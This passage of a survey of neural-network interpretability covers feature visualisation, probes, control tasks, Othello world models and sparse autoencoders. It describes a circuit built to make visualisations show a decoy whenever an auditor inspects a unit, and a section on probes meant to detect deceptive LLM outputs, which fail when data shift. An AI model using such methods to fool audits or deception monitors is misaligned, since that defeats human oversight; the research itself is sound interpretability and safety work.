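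Leavitt and Morcos also pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether it needed to learn selective units at all. They therefore added a term to the training objective that let them raise or lower selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that Leavitt and Morcos's follow-up work found that more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors), while less selectivity helped them cope with natural disturbances of the image. The 2023 paper's own experiments indicated that selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the training set.

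A researcher who visualises only the units with the clearest class preference is choosing the ones that are easiest to interpret, and may leave out others that the network depends on just as much.

### Fooling the pictures

The practical value of a picture depends on whether it lets a viewer predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Judy Borowski and colleagues studied such predictions from synthetic and natural images in 2021, and Roland Zimmermann and colleagues studied whether the pictures help people understand what causes a unit's response. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues sum up this research by writing that the pictures appear to provide some information, but that people often struggle to make sense of them.

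Better regularisers could help if people struggle only because the pictures look odd. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a deeper problem, that even a clear picture might not show how a unit responds to natural images. They first altered a network to create a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

They took an existing feather unit F and doughnut unit D, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for natural images and 0 for images at any stage of feature visualisation. Three more units complete the circuit. With k as a large constant, it is equivalent to

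B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A copies the feather unit. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A copies the doughnut unit, and the gradient leads the search towards doughnuts. Such circuits, added throughout the last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet network, could make the pictures show anything, including the Mona Lisa. Changing every picture in the layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier that separates photographs from visualisation inputs was right 99.49% of the time.

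Another trick, which needed no classifier, was to add units with biases low enough to keep them inactive on natural images. This worked because built images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. The added units became active only once the search had pushed activations beyond the natural range, and from then on they determined the picture. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly identical pictures without changing accuracy.

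These altered networks are artificial, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the situation may rarely be plausible. But it would matter if, for example, a regulator relied on pictures to audit a company's model. The doughnut picture does excite unit A, but it would be a mistake to infer that A responds to doughnuts in photographs. The photographs that activate A most strongly would expose this particular circuit, because they would show feathers. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining the two kinds of evidence, but they also cite work by Nanfack and colleagues in which strongest-activating images could be manipulated too.

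### A check on an ordinary network

An unaltered network has no hidden classifier, but built images might still take a different route through its layers. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with the output units of Inception-V1, whose classes are known. They recorded the activations in each layer for natural images of a class and for feature visualisations of the same class, and measured their similarity by rank correlation. To make layers comparable, they put the result on a scale:

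(s_v − s_d) / (s_s − s_d)

Here s_v is the similarity between a class's visualisations and its natural images, s_s is the similarity between natural images of the same class, and s_d is the similarity between natural images of different classes. A score of 1 means a built picture of a cat activates a layer as another cat photograph would. A score of 0 means it resembles cat photographs no more than an aeroplane photograph does.

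The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. It rose in the last third, as expected, because the search was aimed at the last layer. The researchers concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images.

Some mismatch in the early layers is harmless, because a built image has unusual colours and no ordinary background, so those layers should respond to it differently. The paper allows for this, but the mismatch continued into the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. This is strong evidence against using the pictures to explain the whole process from pixels to answer. It is weaker evidence against a narrower claim, such as that floppy ears raise the score for a dog, because an image could show the ears correctly while exciting the earlier units in an unusual way. The check also requires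 knowing the right answer for each unit, so it is harder to apply to hidden units, which are the ones people most need the pictures to understand.

### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better version of the method could avoid these problems. Suppose the search finds the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, and someone then has to predict the activation for a new input. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The paper proves that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the pictures to predict activations can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

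Very different functions can reach their minimum and maximum at the same inputs. On inputs from 0 to 1, x^20 and 1 − (1 − x)^20 both rise steadily from 0 to 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.000001 and the second about 0.999999. So pictures of the inputs that produce the lowest and highest activations can't even show whether the activation at 0.5 is high or low.

The paper considers twelve kinds of function, and the guarantee fails for nearly all of them, including linear functions of more than one input. For example, the functions 0.9x1 + 0.1x2 and 0.1x1 + 0.9x2 have the same best input, (1, 1), if each pixel can range from 0 to 1, but at (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1. If the inputs instead had a fixed length, as in 2009, the best inputs would be (0.99, 0.11) and (0.11, 0.99), and the picture would reveal the weights. This fix does not work for deep units in general, because they have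 no single set of weights to reveal.

The theorem on feature visualisation's guarantees shows only that, for each function, some other function with the same extremes behaves differently. Training might rarely produce that other function, so the theorem does not establish how often the pictures mislead in practice. The case for using feature visualisation therefore has to rest on experiments with particular networks, not on the search having found a maximum.

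Defenders of feature visualisation differed in how much they claimed for it. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and presented it as one building block among several. Google Research's announcement *Feature Visualization* (2017), published the same day, said the method could show what every neuron in a strong vision model detects. The later tests count heavily against this broad claim but are compatible with the cautious one. Geirhos and colleagues themselves call the pictures useful for exploring a network, though not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

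### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use activation maximisation, often with little change to the basic search. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses almost the same update rule as the 2009 paper. Much of the newer work changes either the constraint or what the image has to excite.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) builds images for groups of units that contribute to a prediction. It uses magnitude-constrained optimisation, a 2023 method that describes an image as a sum of waves and fixes the strength of each wave at a level typical of natural images. The search can change only the waves' positions, so it can't fill the image with fine noise. This gives the image a natural balance of coarse and fine detail but does not ensure that it looks natural, because waves of natural strength in random positions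 look like cloudy noise. The paper's claim that the method keeps the result within the range of natural images is therefore too strong.

*SALVE* (2025) builds images to excite features found by a sparse autoencoder, rather than single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, which serve as the features. The method uses familiar constraints on the images, such as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Targeting features may avoid some mixtures like the one of cats, foxes and cars, but an image that strongly excites a feature can be just as unrepresentative as one that excites a unit.

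*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that constraining the images with hand-designed regularisers may introduce biases from outside the network. It proposes a method called EnergyDPS, which it describes as giving a lossless visualisation of internal units. The layer-by-layer comparison with natural images would be a suitable test of that claim.

The method has also spread to neuroscience, where its images can be tested on brains. Earlier researchers used a network-based model to build images that drove cells in V4, part of a macaque's visual cortex. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) extends the approach to human brain scans and reports that its images could change activity across the human visual system. The search for an image uses the model's gradient and no feedback from the brain,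 so an image that only exploited a quirk of the model would be unlikely to produce the predicted response.

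## 2016 to 2026: probes that read a chosen property from activations

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and trains a small classifier to predict it from a trained network's activation vectors. With an image built to excite a hidden unit, the viewer has to decide afterwards what the unit responds to. A probe also gives a score, so nobody has to judge by eye whether two groups of points look separate. But researchers can easily overinterpret a high score, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

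### Training a linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation vector h into a probability for each possible label:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W holds one row of weights for each label, and b holds one bias for each label. With only two labels this reduces to σ(w · h + b), a single direction with a threshold. Training takes four steps:

1. Freeze the network, run it on many inputs whose labels are known, and record the activation vectors from one layer.
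2. Set some of the vectors aside as held-out data.
3. Adjust W and b by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the correct label.
4. Report how often the probe is right on the held-out data.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, presented linear probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. The comparison fits in one respect, because training a probe does not change the network's weights.

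Scoring on held-out data identifies directions like Bullinaria's, which fitted the training words but failed on new ones. But a probe measures only the property it was trained to predict. A digit probe on the house-number network would have given an accuracy for each layer but missed the separate clusters for light and dark backgrounds, which were visible in a plot without anyone having to specify them first.

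### Probes in every layer

Alain and Bengio used the network's own classes as the labels. They trained probes on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, at the pixels and after each of 16 blocks of layers:

| Position in the network | Inputs to each probe | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
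| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The error fell at almost every step, although the training objective applied only to the final output. Some of the fall may be because probes on later blocks had more inputs, since Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by reducing each feature map to a single number. But the error also fell within each group of blocks, where the number of inputs stayed the same, so probe size can't be the whole explanation.

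Linear probes do better on later layers, even though no layer can contain information about the photograph that the layer below lacked. This is possible because a linear probe measures only how much of the information a weighted sum can extract. In exclusive-or, for example, a weighted sum can extract the answer from the two hidden units but not from the inputs.

Even random layers can make information easier for a probe to read. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that had not been trained. A probe's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained network.

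Probes can also reveal faults that a falling training error does not. Alain and Bengio built a network with 128 layers, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network then learned its task, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped half.

### Diagnostic classifiers for recurrent networks

Elman judged his plots of hidden paths by eye. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to test whole strategies against such paths.

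Their network read arithmetic expressions with brackets, one symbol at a time, and had to give the value at the end. It had 15 gated recurrent units, which differ from Elman's units in having learned gates that control how much earlier activity each unit keeps. Hupkes and colleagues considered two strategies. A recursive strategy works out the value inside the current brackets and stores the unfinished outer part for later. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. For 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), the two strategies need different values along the way:

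| Just read | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | last bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Recursive | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues first plotted the activations. Two units changed sharply whenever the cumulative strategy would have switched between adding and subtracting, but one of them had almost no weight on the output. They concluded that plots gave intriguing clues about single units but did not show anything spread over several.

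They then trained linear probes to predict each strategy's values from the hidden activity at every step. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, longer than any in training, the predictions correlated with the cumulative values at 0.95 and with the recursive values at 0.52. The 0.52 correlation is not strong evidence that the network also computed the recursive values, because both strategies always end with the same number.

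The match was poor for expressions with brackets nested to the right, such as 5 − (2 − (3 + 7)). These should be easy with the cumulative strategy, but the network made larger errors on them. The probes' predictions also changed gradually at every step, whereas the strategy's values jump when a number arrives and then stay constant. Hupkes and colleagues therefore claimed only that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy. The probes gave a more precise finding than any of their plots had, and also showed where the approximation fails.

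### Syntax trees as distances

Researchers can probe for a structure as well as a label. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away despite being right next to it in the sentence.

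The structural probe is a table of numbers, B, that transforms every word's activation vector before measuring distance:

d(i, j)² = (B(h_i − h_j)) · (B(h_i − h_j))

Hewitt and Manning trained a single B for all sentences to make these squared distances as close as possible to the distances in trees drawn by linguists. To get a tree for a new sentence, they connected its words with the set of links that had the smallest total distance.

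They used squared distances because these worked better in practice, and geometry suggests why. Suppose one word has three dependents, each one link from it and therefore two links from one another. With ordinary distances, the word would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of dependents, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, the word can go at (0, 0, 0) and its dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each dependent is at a squared distance of 1 from the word and 2 from each other dependent. The same construction works for any tree if each link gets its own perpendicular direction.

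Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT, two language models that had learned from ordinary text without seeing any parse trees. This is the share of links that the probe placed correctly:

| Source of the word vectors | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to its neighbour | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors with an untrained layer on top | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

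The untrained layer had the same size and the same probe, so the gap of 17 to 23 points must come from what the models had learned. The trees also took up only a small part of these layers' 1,024 dimensions, since letting B keep more than 64 or 128 brought no improvement.

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) applied the probe to BERT's word vectors and plotted the results with PCA. It coloured each link by how far its length differed from the ideal, and found that lengths varied systematically with the grammatical relation. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the squared distance is designed to show whether two words are linked in the tree, but not the type or direction of the link.

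The method is still in use. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applied it to BERT and four other models, including GPT-2 and GPT-J. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt cautions that a probe can show only whether a model encodes syntax in a way that this kind of probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax.

### Control tasks

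A larger probe can extract more, but some of what it finds may be its own work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a second task whose labels are random. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 labels such as "singular noun", they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed. If "cat" gets label 17, it has label 17 in every sentence. No language model has any reason to encode these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

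selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

This is unrelated to the class selectivity of single units. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

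The larger probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the task with random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise so many random labels could also have memorised much of the grammar. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right, which it could do by memorising the labels of common words, since these make up a large part of any text.

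A probe with a hidden layer predicted links in the parse tree more accurately than a simpler probe, at 92.3% against 89.0%, but it scored slightly higher still on its control task, at 93.0%. A simple probe may miss some information about syntax, so Hewitt and Liang suggested using a larger one in such cases and choosing its settings for high selectivity. Dropout, the usual method of restraining a probe, did not reliably help.

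Bullinaria's random groups served the same purpose in the 1990s, but he gave each point its own random label and measured the fit on the same points. That version would be of little use with held-out data, because every probe would score at chance on fresh random labels. Giving each word a fixed random label lets a probe succeed on new sentences by memorising, which is the failure Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure. They don't cite Bullinaria, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

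Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there, and the word alone is a good guide to its part of speech.

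Low selectivity is hard to interpret because it can come from a powerful probe or from a layer in which words are easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a new kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on the control task's random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap would have made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The paper questioned the assumption that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone.

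Researchers now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it when patched into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The paper evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

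### Information that the network does not use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations themselves encode the property. The network may still not use that property. For example, the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network contains the count of active inputs, but the network does not use it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe could read a property that was not useful during training. They trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. The researchers then used a probe to classify new sentences as past or present tense. For one typical design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network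 trained on the same amount of data of mixed tense.

Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text, and the networks' own training did not penalise keeping it. When Ravichander and colleagues used the same design with random initial word vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%.

A more direct approach is to remove the information and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe for a property and then removed the direction it used. For a direction w of length 1, the new activation vector is

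h′ = h − (w · h)w

so w · h′ is zero for every input. A second probe may still find the property along another direction, so they repeated the process until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. They then let BERT's last step predict words from what was left. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of the words right, since in this experiment it could see them. Its layers have 768 dimensions.

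| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after random removal | Words right after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

Removing 264 random directions from BERT's activations lowered its word-prediction accuracy by less than five points, while removing the directions that carried part of speech lowered it by 32. Probes could also easily decode the start of a phrase, with accuracy well above the 59% that a constant guess would get, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it. Across six properties, probe accuracy had practically no correlation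 with the drop in word-prediction accuracy.

They also concluded that grammatical relations matter for predicting words, but their evidence is much weaker. They removed 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and removing as many at random did nearly as much damage. In a second experiment, which hid the words that BERT had to predict, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% whichever directions they removed. The method can't separate the effect of a property from general damage when the property takes up almost the whole layer.

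### The board inside an Othello network

In a network trained on the board game Othello, intervention supported a probe's findings. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained version. When they excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, which removed about a quarter of all games, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network could not have simply memorised games.

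Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes on the trained network misclassified 20% to 23% of squares, depending on the layer. Always answering "empty" would misclassify 47%. A probe that perfectly distinguished empty squares from occupied ones but picked colours at random would misclassify about 24%, so the linear probes had recovered hardly any information about colour. Probes with a hidden layer did far better, with an error of 1.7% in the seventh layer. The same kind of probe had errors of about 26% on an untrained network, which makes it unlikely that the probes were computing the board state themselves.

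To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed it. They chose a disc to turn from white to black, for example, and adjusted the activation vector x until the probe reported the altered board:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the cross-entropy between the probe's reading and the target board, and α is the step size. The same search produces feature visualisations when applied to pixels instead of activations. Later layers also receive information from earlier moves that still describes the old board, so the researchers repeated the change in every following layer.

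Turning one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, so the network's predictions will match the new board only if many outputs change correctly at once. A random disturbance would be very unlikely to cause this. Li and colleagues reported that the predictions followed the altered board, and concluded that the network's internal representation of the board plays a causal role. They limited their claim to "certain situations", but this is still much better evidence than probe accuracy alone.

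*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) showed that a linear probe could read the board from the same network. The labels had to be "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of black and white. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can give it. A linear probe can thus fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even when the network encodes the information simply. Nanda and colleagues also changed the predicted moves by shifting activations along the directions they had found.

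*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the structure of what it represents. To meet this standard, an Othello model's internal board would have to change with each move as the real board does, and probes applied to separate positions do not test whether it does.

### Probes for deception

In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained probes to detect deceptive text from a large language model's activations, hoping to monitor models automatically. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested probes on deceptive and honest arguments, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters, and exceeded 90% on versions trained for reasoning.

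They also removed directions one after another, much as Elazar and colleagues had, and found between 20 and nearly 100 that encoded deception. The models may use fewer than this, since any feature of the text that tends to accompany deception could supply some of the directions. Larger models also have more dimensions in which to find them.

A probe's high score means less when the test data resemble the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five kinds of deception probe, and three reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the same kind. On a combination of two data sets unlike the training data, the best probe reached 0.722.

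Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on one set, AI Liar, but the best score on the other, which used role-play, was 0.706. The paper offers a convincing explanation. The honest and deceptive examples in the training data had the same answers and differed only in the instructions before them, so a probe could have done well in training by detecting an instruction to deceive, without detecting deception in the answer. AI Liar has a similar design, whereas in the role-play set the answer itself distinguishes honest examples from deceptive ones.

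Model size may matter too. The paper cites a probe by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that scored 0.964 on the same role-play data with a 70-billion-parameter model. But the probe was also trained differently, so the difference in score may not be due to the model.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar weakness. Deception probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became unreliable when the data changed. After training on text in varied styles, probes on models of 4 and 27 billion parameters averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the weakness, not a basic limit of the method. This is good evidence about changes of style, but the role-play data differed in what made an answer deceptive, and training on more varied styles might not help a probe with that.

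## 2021 to 2026: from single units to sparse features

Probes test for a property chosen in advance. To find out what a language model represents without choosing one, researchers first looked at the inputs that most strongly activate each hidden unit, as they had with image networks. This method often fails on language models because many of their units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A label for such a unit describes only the inputs the researcher happened to see. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. NETtalk's units also had several roles, but those all concerned letters and sounds.

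### One unit, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily this can mislead. They ran 624,712 sentences from four data sets through BERT and recorded the activations in its last layer for a marker that stands for the whole sentence. For each unit they studied, they read the ten sentences with the highest activations in one data set, then did the same in another. Unit 221 appeared to have a different meaning each time:

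| Data set | Examples of the strongest sentences for unit 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Historical events, starting with a date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that activated a unit most strongly or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 units but for only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were real. However, they changed between data sets, and the average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four. Annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions in activation space, about the same rate as for single units.

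Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to geometry. Each data set occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences on similar subjects lie close together. Within one region, the points furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a subject, even if the direction doesn't represent that subject. In another data set's region, the furthest points share a different subject.

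Some directions in BERT did have a consistent meaning. For about 1.6% of pairs of a unit and a common word, the word's frequency rose steadily with the unit's activation in all four data sets, or fell steadily in all four. This would almost never happen by chance. But a reader who saw only the ten sentences that most activated a unit would struggle to tell these cases from those where the consistent meaning was an illusion.

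### Five features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation for polysemantic units. A network may need to represent more features, or properties of its input, than it has units. It can do this by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement they called superposition. They admitted that "feature" is hard to define. Their working definition, which they called slightly circular, was a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit.

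Their toy model squeezes n features through m hidden units, where m is smaller than n, and tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The vector x lists the true strengths of the features, and each column of W is one feature's direction. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative values with zero. The loss L adds up the squared errors over many inputs, weighting each feature's error by its importance I_i. Each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

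With five features and two hidden units, the result depended on S. When features were usually present, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest, much as PCA would. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon, with 72° between neighbours:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
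|---|---|---|
| A (0°) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B (72°) | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C (144°) | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D (216°) | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E (288°) | 0.31 | −0.95 |

An activation of 0.31 in unit 1 could mean that B is on, that E is on, or that A is weakly present, so someone who plotted only unit 1 could not tell which.

To read feature A, the model multiplies the hidden vector by A's direction. If only A is on, the reading is 1. If only B or E is on, the reading should be 0 but is cos 72°, or 0.31. If only C or D is on, it is cos 144°, or −0.81. This error is called interference. The ReLU removes the negative readings without changing the positive ones, and a negative bias can remove the unwanted positive readings. For example, if every direction has a length of 1.20 and the bias is −0.45, any single feature at full strength gives a reading of 1, and the other four readings are 0. Weaker features come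 out too low, with a true strength of 0.5 read as 0.28.

The scheme fails when certain features occur together. With unit-length directions, A and C together give the hidden vector (0.19, 0.59), the same vector that B alone gives at a strength of 0.62, so no method of reading the two units could tell these cases apart.

Sparsity matters because it makes features less likely to occur together. If each of the five features is independently present half of the time, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs. If each is present 10% of the time, this falls to 8%, and at 1% it is about 0.1%. The model can then represent three extra features with only occasional errors. Larger layers can represent many more, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

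Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in small networks with artificial data, and warned that the neat shapes might be partly a quirk of their model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features, and describes an intermediate range in which a layer represents more features than it has units but still leaves some out.

Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one unit that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the unit responds only to A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but can only narrow the next word to three candidates for the other inputs, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, the network can narrow the next word to two candidates for every input, and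 the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a unit with two unrelated meanings, even though the network stores no features along overlapping directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store sparse features in superposition, a researcher has to find the directions without knowing what any of them represent. Sparse autoencoders, like the one in SALVE, learn such directions from recorded activation vectors. The autoencoder has a hidden layer of its own, usually much larger than the layer under study, and each unit in it is a candidate feature:

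f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

Now x is the activation vector, f_i(x) is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction, and c is a constant vector. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises total feature strength, so training favours solutions with few active features.

The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. When A is on, the hidden vector is (1, 0). An autoencoder that has learned the five directions could rebuild this vector as A at strength 1, or as B and E at strength 1.62 each. Both are exact, but their penalties are 1 and 3.24, so the penalty favours the correct answer. If A and C are both on, however, it favours the wrong answer, B alone, which has a penalty of 0.62 instead of 2. The penalty therefore favours the correct answer only when the features are sparse.

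Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 units. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. They published a page for each feature, which shows:

- a histogram of how often the feature reaches each level of activation;
- passages of text, taken from several of those levels, with a darker background on the tokens (words or pieces of words) where the feature is more active;
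- the tokens whose probability the feature raises or lowers most;
- underlining on the tokens that the model predicts better or worse after ablation of the feature.

Showing text from several activation levels guards against part of the BERT illusion, because a unit can look consistent at its strongest activations and respond to other things at weaker ones. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Arabic's share rose from 25% at the feature's weakest activations to 98% at its strongest. The unit that correlated best with this feature responded to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic was only a small part.

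The autoencoder sees only activations, never the model's output, so the effects on output are an independent test. To set a feature to a chosen strength s, a researcher changes the activation vector to

x′ = x + (s − f_i(x)) d_i

Setting a feature's activation to zero is called ablation, and setting it to a large value is called steering. Ablating the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues also held one feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a prompt that counted from 1 to 10. In such tests, the generated text matched their interpretation of the feature.

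They had picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to analyse. For a broader comparison, one author scored 162 features and units without knowing which were which. The median unit scored 0, which meant he could not suggest what it represented. The median for samples of feature activity was 12, and he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, where both groups worked. They analysed the residual stream halfway through the network. The residual stream is the vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on a typical token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, to other bridges and monuments. It also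 responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge.

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but ten times a feature's maximum activation is far outside the range that ordinary text would cause. Ablating the feature when it is active at normal strengths is a better guide to how the model uses it on ordinary text.

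### Attribution graphs

A feature page shows the inputs that activate a feature and its effect on the output, but not the steps in between. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic connected features in attribution graphs. They replaced parts of the model with a variant of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input. Then, for a single prompt, they fixed the parts of the calculation that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. This makes the remaining effect of one feature on another linear, so each arrow's value is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two. Sanger used the same product for single units in 1989.

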